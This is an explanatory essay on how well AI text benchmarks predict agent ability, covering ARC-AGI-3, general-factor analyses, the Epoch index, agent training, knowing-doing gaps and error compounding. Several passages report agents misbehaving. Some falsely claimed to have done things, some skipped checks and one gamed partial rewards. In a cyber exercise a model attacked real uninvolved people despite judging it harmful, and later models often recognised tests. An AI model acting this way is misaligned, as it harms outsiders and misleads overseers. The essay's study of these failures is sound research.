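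ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is no longer a text test. It consists of hundreds of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each move does and what counts as winning. When ARC Prize (2026) announced it, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored 0.26%. The Decoder later reported 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal give more recent scores.

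| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not given |

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. GPT-6 Astra's adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The large gap between the columns suggests that limited memory caused much of what looked like a lack of intelligence.

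GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The number of moves is close to what Chollet wants to measure, because it reflects how much experience a player needs within a game, but it leaves out the experience the model gained in training before the game began.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics provides stronger evidence against the recall explanation, because a model cannot recall a proof that does not yet exist. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, remained unproven until November 2026. Faisal credits the proof to Levent Alpöge working with Anthropic's Claude.

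On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The question dates from the late 1970s and concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has plus signs. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs have versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

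AI systems have had many other such successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong author djbinder, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Finding a counterexample sometimes takes little more than a long search, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

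Good answers are therefore not only recall of public writing, at least in mathematics. A forgotten paper might contain the answer to an obscure problem, but forgotten papers are very unlikely to contain answers to a third of the most discussed ones. The models may well be combining techniques they have read about, but mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known techniques, so this does not distinguish the models from mathematicians.

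The proofs are much weaker evidence of the ability to act in the world. A mathematical problem has an exactly stated goal, a program can check each step of a formal proof, and a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power. Someone negotiating a lease has a vaguer goal and may not get a second chance. A list of solved problems also shows what models can do on their best attempts, while an employer might care more about how often they fail. A person worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof does not show what the model could have done alone.

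On the other hand, finding a long proof probably takes some of the same abilities as acting. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize organisers think the new proofs and ARC-AGI-3 both require acquiring goals, planning, remembering and exploring. GPT-5.6 Sol's results cast some doubt on how closely the two go together. The model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks of points and lines, but did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to a harness that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. So the model's mathematical ability did not ensure good play, but its first scores understated how well it could play.

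### How researchers look for a general ability

To learn whether text tests measure one broad ability or many separate ones, researchers compare many models on many tests, because a single model's successes cannot show this. Psychologists have done the same with people for over a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average Pearson correlation between such tests at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor, a single statistical dimension that affects all the tests, accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people.

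Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such a dimension. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Office tasks | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
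| A | 20% | 20% | 40% | −41 | 14 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 20% | −17 | −28 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 60% | 6 | 14 |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% | 52 | 0 |

The average on each test is 50%, and the calculation uses each score's distance from that average. The first component has weights of 0.64 for coding and 0.54 each for maths and office tasks, so Model A's value is 0.64 × (−30) + 0.54 × (−30) + 0.54 × (−10), or about −41. Because all the weights are positive, this component works like an overall score. It accounts for 78% of the variation. The second component has weights of 0 for coding, −0.71 for maths and 0.71 for office tasks, so it separates models that are better at office tasks from those better at maths. It accounts for another 20%.

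Even with a figure of 78%, forecasts for a particular model can be far off. If we knew only model B's first component, we would estimate its maths and office scores at about 41% each, but its actual scores are 60% and 20%. A strong general component means that models tend to do well or badly on all the tests, but a particular model can still depart from that pattern on the test we care about.

### What the comparisons found

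*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early analysis, found several abilities in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. It used factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis but also allows for measurement error. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors together accounted for 82% of the variation. Burnell and colleagues interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (how well a model predicts the next piece of text).

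Language modelling had a correlation of 0.43 with comprehension and only 0.22 with reasoning, and the second figure was too uncertain to rule out zero. Models further trained to follow instructions tended to do better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so skill at predicting text was not the same as skill at answering questions. Mixing models with and without this training may partly explain the low correlation with reasoning.

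The sample was also small, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on one standard measure of fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.9. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method better suited to small samples and again found three factors.

Ilić and Gignac studied far more models, starting with 3,862 from a public repository and removing near-copies until 591 remained. They found a general factor in the scores on 12 text tests, plus a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Larger models did better on both factors, though with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac do not conclude that the models are intelligent. They call the general factor "artificial general ability" because it might reflect achievement, meaning what a model has learned, more than an ability to deal with new problems. Chollet draws a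 similar distinction, and correlations between scores cannot show which of the two the factor mainly reflects.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The general factor in people accounts for a much smaller share. Models' intelligence could be more unified than people's, but there are simpler explanations for the difference.

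Kearns argues that the general factor in language models' test scores is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Similarly, if we tested children aged 4 to 16 on reading, arithmetic and jumping, we would find a strong general factor, and it would mostly be age. When Kearns estimated abilities partly from a model's size, and then estimated test scores from those abilities with allowance for error, the dominant factor disappeared. This method also predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than an approach based on principal components.

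A general factor also describes only how models differ from one another. If every model failed a task, that task would add nothing to the variation, and the factor would look just as strong. Haznitrama and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind with three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. People who could see a record of their earlier moves scored close to 100%. Several models scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures, although they also had a record of their moves. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to the pictures. These failures are compatible with a general factor, because a model can do better than other models on all the usual tests and still fail at something people find easy.

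### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It relies on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who have sat different papers. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply the score rises with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Epoch fits all these numbers together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

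If the coding test in the table above has a difficulty of 0 and α is 1, model D's score of 80% gives it a capability of 1.39, and model C's score of 60% gives it 0.41. On a harder test with a difficulty of 3 and the same α, we would expect scores of 17% for D and 7% for C, although neither has taken it. The index can therefore compare old and new models that have few tests in common. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

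The distances on this scale depend heavily on the formula. The curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88% on every benchmark. Lewis objects that nobody has shown this to be true and that other curves can fit the data equally well. Another curve would change some of the distances between models but mostly keep their order. The index is therefore better evidence of which model is more capable than of how much more capable it is.

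Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to scores from both text tests and agent benchmarks. The first component captures about half of the variation. In that component, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has a weight of 0.30. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair software, has a weight of 0.23, and Balrog, a collection of games, has 0.27. All three weights are positive, so models that gave better written answers also tended to be better at these kinds of action.

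Epoch AI separately compared 15 benchmarks, calculating rank correlations for every pair that at least five models had taken. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. A model's rank on one test therefore predicted its rank on a test in another field nearly as well as on a test in the same field. But some of these benchmarks include models released years apart, and newer models beat much older ones at almost everything. Correlations can be much weaker among models of the same age and ability.

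### One deep ability or many separate efforts

Epoch offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability affects every task, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Test scores would have a strong first principal component in either world.

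The second component in Epoch's analysis is slight evidence for the contingent world. Its largest positive weights are on agent tasks, such as doing office work in a simulated company and operating a desktop computer. It has negative weights on video questions, a visual physics test and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software. If one deep ability drove all the scores, this work should have made Claude equally outstanding at advanced mathematics, but at the time it had not.

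This evidence is weak, as Epoch acknowledges. The second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have exaggerated any patterns. The data come from 2025 or earlier, and Claude has since contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though that could result from either a deeper general ability or additional work on mathematics.

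There is also good evidence that at least some abilities emerge without separate training. GPT-2 began to translate and summarise after training only to predict web pages. Related skills probably improve together, while more distant ones probably need their own training.

Someone who wants to know which new model will be the best agent may not need to know why text scores predict agent skill. The scores will rank the models fairly well as long as developers keep working on both kinds of task. The reason matters when a company trains a model only to pass exams. That training would also make the model a better agent if general intelligence explains the correlation, but not if the correlation exists only because developers train models for both. The reason also matters for kinds of work that nobody has paid to train models on.

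Epoch suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training. ARC-AGI-3 was close to that in March 2026, and the leading models scored almost zero despite their general capability. This seems to support the contingent world, although later results with better memory suggest that the harness was part of the reason for the low scores. The rise in scores since March is harder to interpret, because the models improved in general and their developers also knew about the games.

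### Separating the ability to act

In September 2026, researchers extended the Epoch index from one ability to four. Each model has a value for each ability, and each benchmark has a loading that sets how much that ability counts. The expected score is

g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where the θs are the model's abilities, the as are the benchmark's loadings, d is its difficulty and g is the score one would get by guessing. On a test with four possible answers, g is 0.25.

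The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that matched them most closely. The fluid intelligence axis covers abstract puzzles, including ARC-AGI-2. The scientific knowledge and reasoning axis covers GPQA and similar tests. The agentic capabilities axis covers long tasks, such as repairing software and completing freelance projects. The fourth axis covers older question-answering tests. The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than the single-axis model.

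The researchers also tested people, from the average person up to committees of experts. By the end of August 2026, the best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On the agentic axis they had only about matched a skilled generalist. On fluid intelligence they had probably passed the average person but not experts, though this estimate came before GPT-6 Astra and the December puzzle scores. A single number cannot represent such uneven results. Most people find the puzzles easy and the science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern.

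Models' lead on science questions also shows how narrow a text test can be. On one set of questions about hazardous chemistry, the best model got 81% right, while experts with doctorates in the field got 43%. The researchers attribute the model's higher score more to breadth of recall than to skill at doing science.

The separate agentic axis fits the sceptic's view that answering questions and acting are different abilities, but the data behind it are sparse. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, an average of about six per test-taker. Many different sets of axes fitted the data equally well. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs reached a second solution, which put the human groups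 much lower on the agentic axis.

The age of the benchmarks may also have shaped the axes. The older question-answering tests form their own axis, and nobody had run the tests that define it on leading models. Most agent benchmarks are recent, so some of the separation between acting and answering could come from differences in which models were tested on which benchmarks.

The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. This is plausible for an exam, where a model can lose marks on one topic and gain them on another, but less plausible for booking a trip, where excellent knowledge of geography does not help an agent that enters the wrong date. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

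## How text output is turned into action

A language model cannot move money itself, so it has to request a refund in text, which the harness can then pass to a payment system.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer writes that the $80 headphones in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for the money back. The shop refunds broken goods within 30 days of delivery, and a manager has to approve any refund above $100.

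The harness first gives the model one long text containing the shop's policy, the customer's message and a list of tools. A tool is a program that the harness can run when the model's output calls for it. This shop's tools look up an order, issue a refund and pass the case to a person.

Text tests already cover this kind of reading. If an exam question stated that the headphones cost $80 and arrived 12 days ago, most readers would see at once that the customer should get a refund. Exam questions normally include every fact needed to answer them, but this customer has not mentioned the delivery date. An agent has to notice when a fact is missing and decide whether to look it up, ask the customer or reply straight away.

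To look up an order, the model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format, such as `get_order(4417)`. The harness recognises the format, runs the program and adds the result to the text. Coding tests cover the skill of writing a call correctly, but a correct refund call moves no money if the shop has not connected its refund tool to the payment system.

The result shows a delivery 12 days ago, a price of $80 and no earlier refund. The model then predicts again from the longer text. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write this loop as

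aₜ ~ π(aₜ | u, sₜ), where sₜ = (a₀, o₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here u is the instruction, each a is something the model wrote, and each o is what came back. π gives the probability of every possible output, and ~ means the model draws one of them. Late in a task, much of the model's input is a record of its own actions and their results. The model has to work out the current situation from that record, which a single exam question does not require. For example, after a refund goes through, the text still contains the earlier result showing no refund.

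The model now writes `refund(4417, 80)`, but the payment system takes too long to respond, so it is unclear whether the shop has paid. If the model tries again, the customer could get $160, and if it tells the customer that the money is on its way, that could be false. It should look up the order again. A model might explain this perfectly if a text test asked what to do, but in the loop it has to notice the failure without a prompt. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, point out that some failures produce an error message and others only an empty result.

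Once the order shows a refund of $80, the model writes to the customer without calling another tool, and the harness ends the run. A text test ends after the answer, but an agent can stop too soon or continue and refund the postage as well.

A good final message can hide all of these mistakes. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) tested agents over 23,500 turns of deliberately difficult conversations in finance, healthcare and code generation. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which develops tests for agents. Some of the tested agents claimed to have logged or updated something without calling the tool, and some skipped mandatory compliance checks. "I've refunded your $80" can look like a perfect reply to our customer even if no refund took place. Someone who marked only the reply would miss the error, but the list of tool calls would reveal it.

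### Training on completed tasks

After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of tool use rather than relying on existing writing to teach all this. They use the same −ln p penalty as before, so the model learns to imitate someone who completes tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) had one open model attempt 363 office-type tasks with spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. They kept 3,000 records of nearly perfect attempts and trained another open model, Qwen3.5-122B, to imitate them.

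Developers then let the model attempt tasks itself and reward it for the results. In Mehta and colleagues' set-up, a program inspects what the agent has left behind, such as the contents of a file, and gives the attempt a reward R between 0 and 1. In the basic method that Xi and colleagues describe, each attempt shifts the model's parameters in the direction

R × Σ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

where ∇ ln π is the direction that makes an action more probable. The log-loss uses the same kind of logarithm, but there people wrote the text and every token counts equally. Here the model wrote the text, and the size of the shift depends on how the attempt ended.

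Developers often compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model attempts our refund task eight times. It succeeds twice, receiving a reward of 1 each time, and fails six times, receiving 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable.

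If all eight attempts at a task fail, the model can't learn from comparing them. For this reason, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, leaves out tasks that the model always or never solves. Mehta and colleagues found that only 16.8% of tasks had even one complete success in four attempts, so they gave partial credit, such as 0.8 for meeting eight of ten conditions, and a small reward for using tools and finishing normally. They had earlier tried rewarding separate stretches of an attempt, but the model learned to collect those rewards instead of completing the task.

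Training a model on outcomes makes an output more probable if attempts that contained it tended to succeed, whether or not a person would have written it. The model still computes a probability for every possible next token, so it is mechanically a text predictor. But its probabilities no longer estimate what a person would have written, as people usually mean when they call an agent "only a text predictor".

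Training with a reward also weakens Sutton's objection that nothing makes one of a model's outputs better than another, because the reward does so during training. The model also gets evidence about the results of its own actions, which an imitator of recorded experts lacks. This does not prove that the model has a goal of its own once training ends. The model still starts from imitation, because a model that never succeeds learns nothing from a reward for success.

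Practice on a task can greatly improve a model's performance. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a mock shopping website, and its score rose from 29% to 87%. Training in a text simulation of household chores raised its score there from 27% to 92%. The model's pretraining text was the same before and after, so the improvement came from practice.

Such an improvement may barely change a model's scores on text tests. The model in *Rufus-Air* practised using tools on artificial databases and gained 9.8 points on a benchmark of retail customer service, a task similar to our refund example. Its scores on written tests of mathematics and science stayed level or rose slightly.

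### How far the training carries over

Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B in one environment at a time and tested it in four others.

| Training environment | Gain there (points) | Average gain in the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping website | 58 | 5 |
| Answering questions with a search engine | 15 | 6 |
| Crafting game | 47 | 7 |
| Household chores | 65 | 3 |
| Grid world | 22 | −3 |

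The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere, but individual results varied widely. The shopping score rose from 29% to 47% after training with the search engine, but fell from 29% to 10% after training in the grid world. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step and the shopping website does not, so the model may have come to depend on the list. Training in several environments gave better results overall.

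More varied training improved performance on other kinds of tasks more consistently. Mehta and colleagues' 363 tasks covered 27 categories of office-type work but no software engineering. After both stages of training, the model did better on all five outside benchmarks, by 2.8 to 9.6 points. Two of these were software benchmarks, and on the harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

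The model also tested its work more often. In 731 matched pairs of attempts at software tasks, the share with a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, although the model had never received a reward specifically for testing. This suggests it learned a habit of checking, not just the layout of particular office tools. However, the evidence comes from a single training run, and the small reward for effort may have raised some scores by making the model attempt more. The model gained 17.5 points on new tasks from the training collection, more than on any outside benchmark.

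*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) also reports smaller gains on tasks further from those used in training. On the paper's own scale, the model gained an average of 0.56 in the task families it had practised and 0.63 in new families of the same general type. It gained only 0.24 and 0.16 in families that required a different kind of decision or limited how much the model could probe.

How similar two tasks look is a poor guide to how well skill transfers between them. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), practice at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared agents for simulated science tasks better than practice in a more realistic household simulation did. The paper attributes this to how much information an environment's state contains and how much planning the environment requires. Step-by-step reasoning during training also helped agents keep their ability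 in other domains.

A model can do worse at a familiar task when its tools change. Lv and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, one by imitation and one by reward, until both were almost perfect at map queries and calculations. They then gave some tools random names, kept one tool's familiar name but wrote in its description that agents must not use it, and changed another tool to multiply by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Both versions did worse under such changes. The version trained by imitation tended to keep using memorised names and sequences of calls. The version trained by reward made better use of the descriptions but was poor at recognising that a task was impossible.

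Lv and colleagues trace this last weakness to rewards for reaching an answer. If our customer's headphones had arrived 40 days ago, the agent should refuse the refund. But if its developers had rewarded it only for completed refunds, it would never have earned a reward for refusing.

### Working out the right button and pressing another

An agent may also state the right action when asked and then take a different one, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Our agent might answer correctly that a $150 refund needs a manager's approval and later issue one without asking. The agent may lack an ability that acting requires but answering does not. It may have the ability but not use it because the prompt or harness fails to bring it out (an elicitation gap). Or it may be disposed to do something else even when the set-up allows the right action. The cause matters for forecasting because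 changing the harness can close an elicitation gap quickly, while a missing ability requires more training.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a game much like the one with five levers. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a row of buttons, each of which pays random amounts around its own average. A well-known strategy is to press the button with the highest upper confidence bound, which in its usual form is

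average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. Suppose that after 12 presses, the player has pressed red ten times for an average of 0.5 and green twice for an average of 0.3. Red's value is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 and green's is 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9, so green is the better choice, because the player knows less about it. A button that the player has never pressed comes before both, since the second term grows without limit as n approaches zero.

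Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, had to write out this strategy, calculate the values and press a button based on them. It correctly calculated which button to press 87% of the time. Even when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the highest-valued button among those it had already tried.

The model could work out the right action, because it had just written down each button's value. A harness that pressed the button with the highest calculated value would have been right 87% of the time. The failure looks more like a tendency to stay with options that have already given some reward. When the researchers had the model try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the ideal strategy. That removed most of the need to explore, so the result shows only that the model chose well once it had enough information.

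Reinforcement learning reduced the problem in smaller versions of Gemma 2. They explored more and lost less reward relative to perfect play, and an extra reward for each new button raised the share of buttons they tried from 50% to 70%. This is consistent with a disposition that training can change, but the training could also have taught them a new skill. Schmied and colleagues did not train the 27B model this way, so their results don't show how much of its gap would have closed. Newer models can explore much better, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

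### Needing a tool and not calling it

A different kind of gap appears when models decide whether to call a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without the tool.

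The models either called a tool they did not need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calculator calls on 38% of the arithmetic problems, which was merely wasteful. Llama-3.2-3B made the more serious error of not using a calculator when it needed one on 39% of them.

The researchers trained probes to find where the error arose. A probe is a simple classifier that computes σ(w·h + b), where h is a list of numbers from the model's internal activity, w and b are weights that the researchers fit, and σ is the same curve as in the Epoch index. One probe predicted whether the model needed the tool, and a second predicted whether the model would call it. In the two models whose errors the researchers traced in detail, the first probe was usually right about the need when the model's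 action was wrong.

The two probes' weights also pointed in nearly perpendicular directions at the place in the network that determines the next token, with a cosine similarity close to 0. The same was true of a model with 70 billion parameters. The information about need was therefore present but had little connection to the call.

This is "knowing" only in a weak sense, because the models could not put it into words. When the researchers asked them directly whether they needed a tool, the correlation between their answers and their actual need for one ranged from −0.04 to 0.23. Llama-3.1-8B answered no to every factual question. The probe might also have detected something simpler than a model's awareness of its limits, such as the length of an arithmetic problem. It was less accurate on factual questions, whose wording gives fewer clues to their difficulty.

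Elicitation explains most of this gap. When the researchers used the probe to force or block the tool call, mismatches fell by between 35% and 77%. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the mismatch rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. The researchers had not changed the model, so it must already have been able to write the calls and have contained useful information about when to make them. But they had trained the probe on labelled examples to detect that information, and an ordinary harness has no such probe.

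Asking an agent what it will do can also change what it does. When models were asked about the tool before being given the task, they changed their decision to call it in 18% to 49% of cases.

### Calling an action harmful and taking it

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people uninvolved in it. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that the most severe case caused no real-world harm.

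Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation and added more and more information that the target was a real person outside the exercise. As they added it, the model when asked separately was more likely to say that the action would harm someone and was out of bounds, but it still took the action as often as before when it continued the task. It would have done well on a text test that asked the same question. Most of the other models they tested also showed a gap between their answers and their actions, though for some it depended on the wording of the question.

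Lack of ability does not explain this well, because the model judged the action correctly and holding back takes no skill. Elicitation may explain part of it, since explicitly telling the model not to attack stopped it in most runs. The remaining cases point to disposition. During the task, the model often reasoned that its target was simulated, and the researchers found that its poor arguments always favoured continuing.

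Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured task completion, and that Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Their evidence is indirect because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. Later Anthropic models took such actions much less often in simulated tests, but they also identified the tests as alignment tests more often. The lower rate could therefore reflect a better disposition or only better detection of tests.

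## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent can issue a refund in a handful of steps. Moving the whole shop to a new payment system might take hundreds, and an agent that gets almost every step right could still fail most of the time. In the simplest model of this, the agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, its mistakes are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing two steps is then p × p, and its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. It succeeds half the time when pⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the length at which this happens:

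n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success at each step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |

Raising p from 90% to 95% only doubles the length of task an agent can complete, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% makes that length ten times greater. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. To double the length, p only has to rise to its square root, which takes it from 99% to about 99.5%, and a second doubling takes it to about 99.75%. On a chart, single-step scores would level off just below 100% while the length of the tasks models could finish kept doubling.

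A small gain on a text test can therefore mean a large gain in the ability to act, provided the test measures the kind of step the agent has to take. But the test may be too coarse to show the gain. On 200 questions, a model that is right 99% of the time makes about two mistakes, and one that is right 99.9% of the time usually makes none. Two wrong entries in the answer key could hide a tenfold difference in the length of task the models can complete.

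### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes that spread

Real agents can sometimes recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, so the task length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. This is the same gain it would get from making a tenth as many mistakes. Text tests measure little of this skill. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read failed attempts by an early GPT-4 agent and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better, instead of repeating failed actions.

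A mistake can also make later steps harder by taking the agent somewhere its training did not cover. Researchers have worked out how bad this can get in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. Imagine an imitator that errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the expert would have reached. In the worst case, one error puts it in unfamiliar territory, where it does everything wrong until the end. An error at the first of T steps spoils all T of them, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

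ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this kind in 2010, usually written as εT², where ε is the error rate and T is the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 spoiled steps in a task of 100 steps and 40 in a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the bound. An imitator that recovered immediately from every error would spoil an average of only 0.1 and 0.2 steps, respectively. The bound describes the worst case, and errors do less damage in many environments. Ortega and colleagues proposed training in which the expert shows what to do in situations the learner has reached through its own actions. This can make the number of spoiled steps grow closer to linearly, because the learner practises recovering.

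Sinha and colleagues measured how real models depart from the pⁿ formula, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the researchers name one word and the model adds its number to a running total. They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, so they would have scored about the same on a text test with a single addition. Over many turns, larger models stayed accurate for much longer. By turn 15, the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of a perfect record, which means it averaged no better than about 95% per turn.

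The models also became less accurate as they went on. To test whether this was only because they had more text to read, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with an invented one and varied how many of its answers were wrong. Accuracy on turn 100 was lower when the record contained more errors, even though its length was the same. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when the earlier answers were all correct, but they still got worse when the record contained errors.

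This resembles the five levers, where a model treated its own pull as evidence about which lever was best. The remedy here was simpler, which was to have the model write out its reasoning before answering. Versions of Qwen3 that did this were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their developers had trained them with rewards for success, which may have weakened the tendency to continue whatever came before. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, while large models answering without written reasoning failed beyond six.

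All these models are from 2025 or earlier. A short computer program could do the additions perfectly, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including the shopping website and the simulated household. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted curves to 10,664 recorded attempts at tasks of different lengths. A pⁿ curve fitted best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. In the other eight, success held steady and then dropped sharply, and some strong models stayed almost perfect until the task reached a critical length. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the choice of model.

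### Measuring length in human time

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR uses time because nobody can say how many steps there are in most real tasks, such as fixing a bug. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.

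An agent then attempts each task six times, with software scoring the results. METR fits a curve to them:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, σ is the S-shaped function from the Epoch index, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. A typical value of β is 0.6, which means each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

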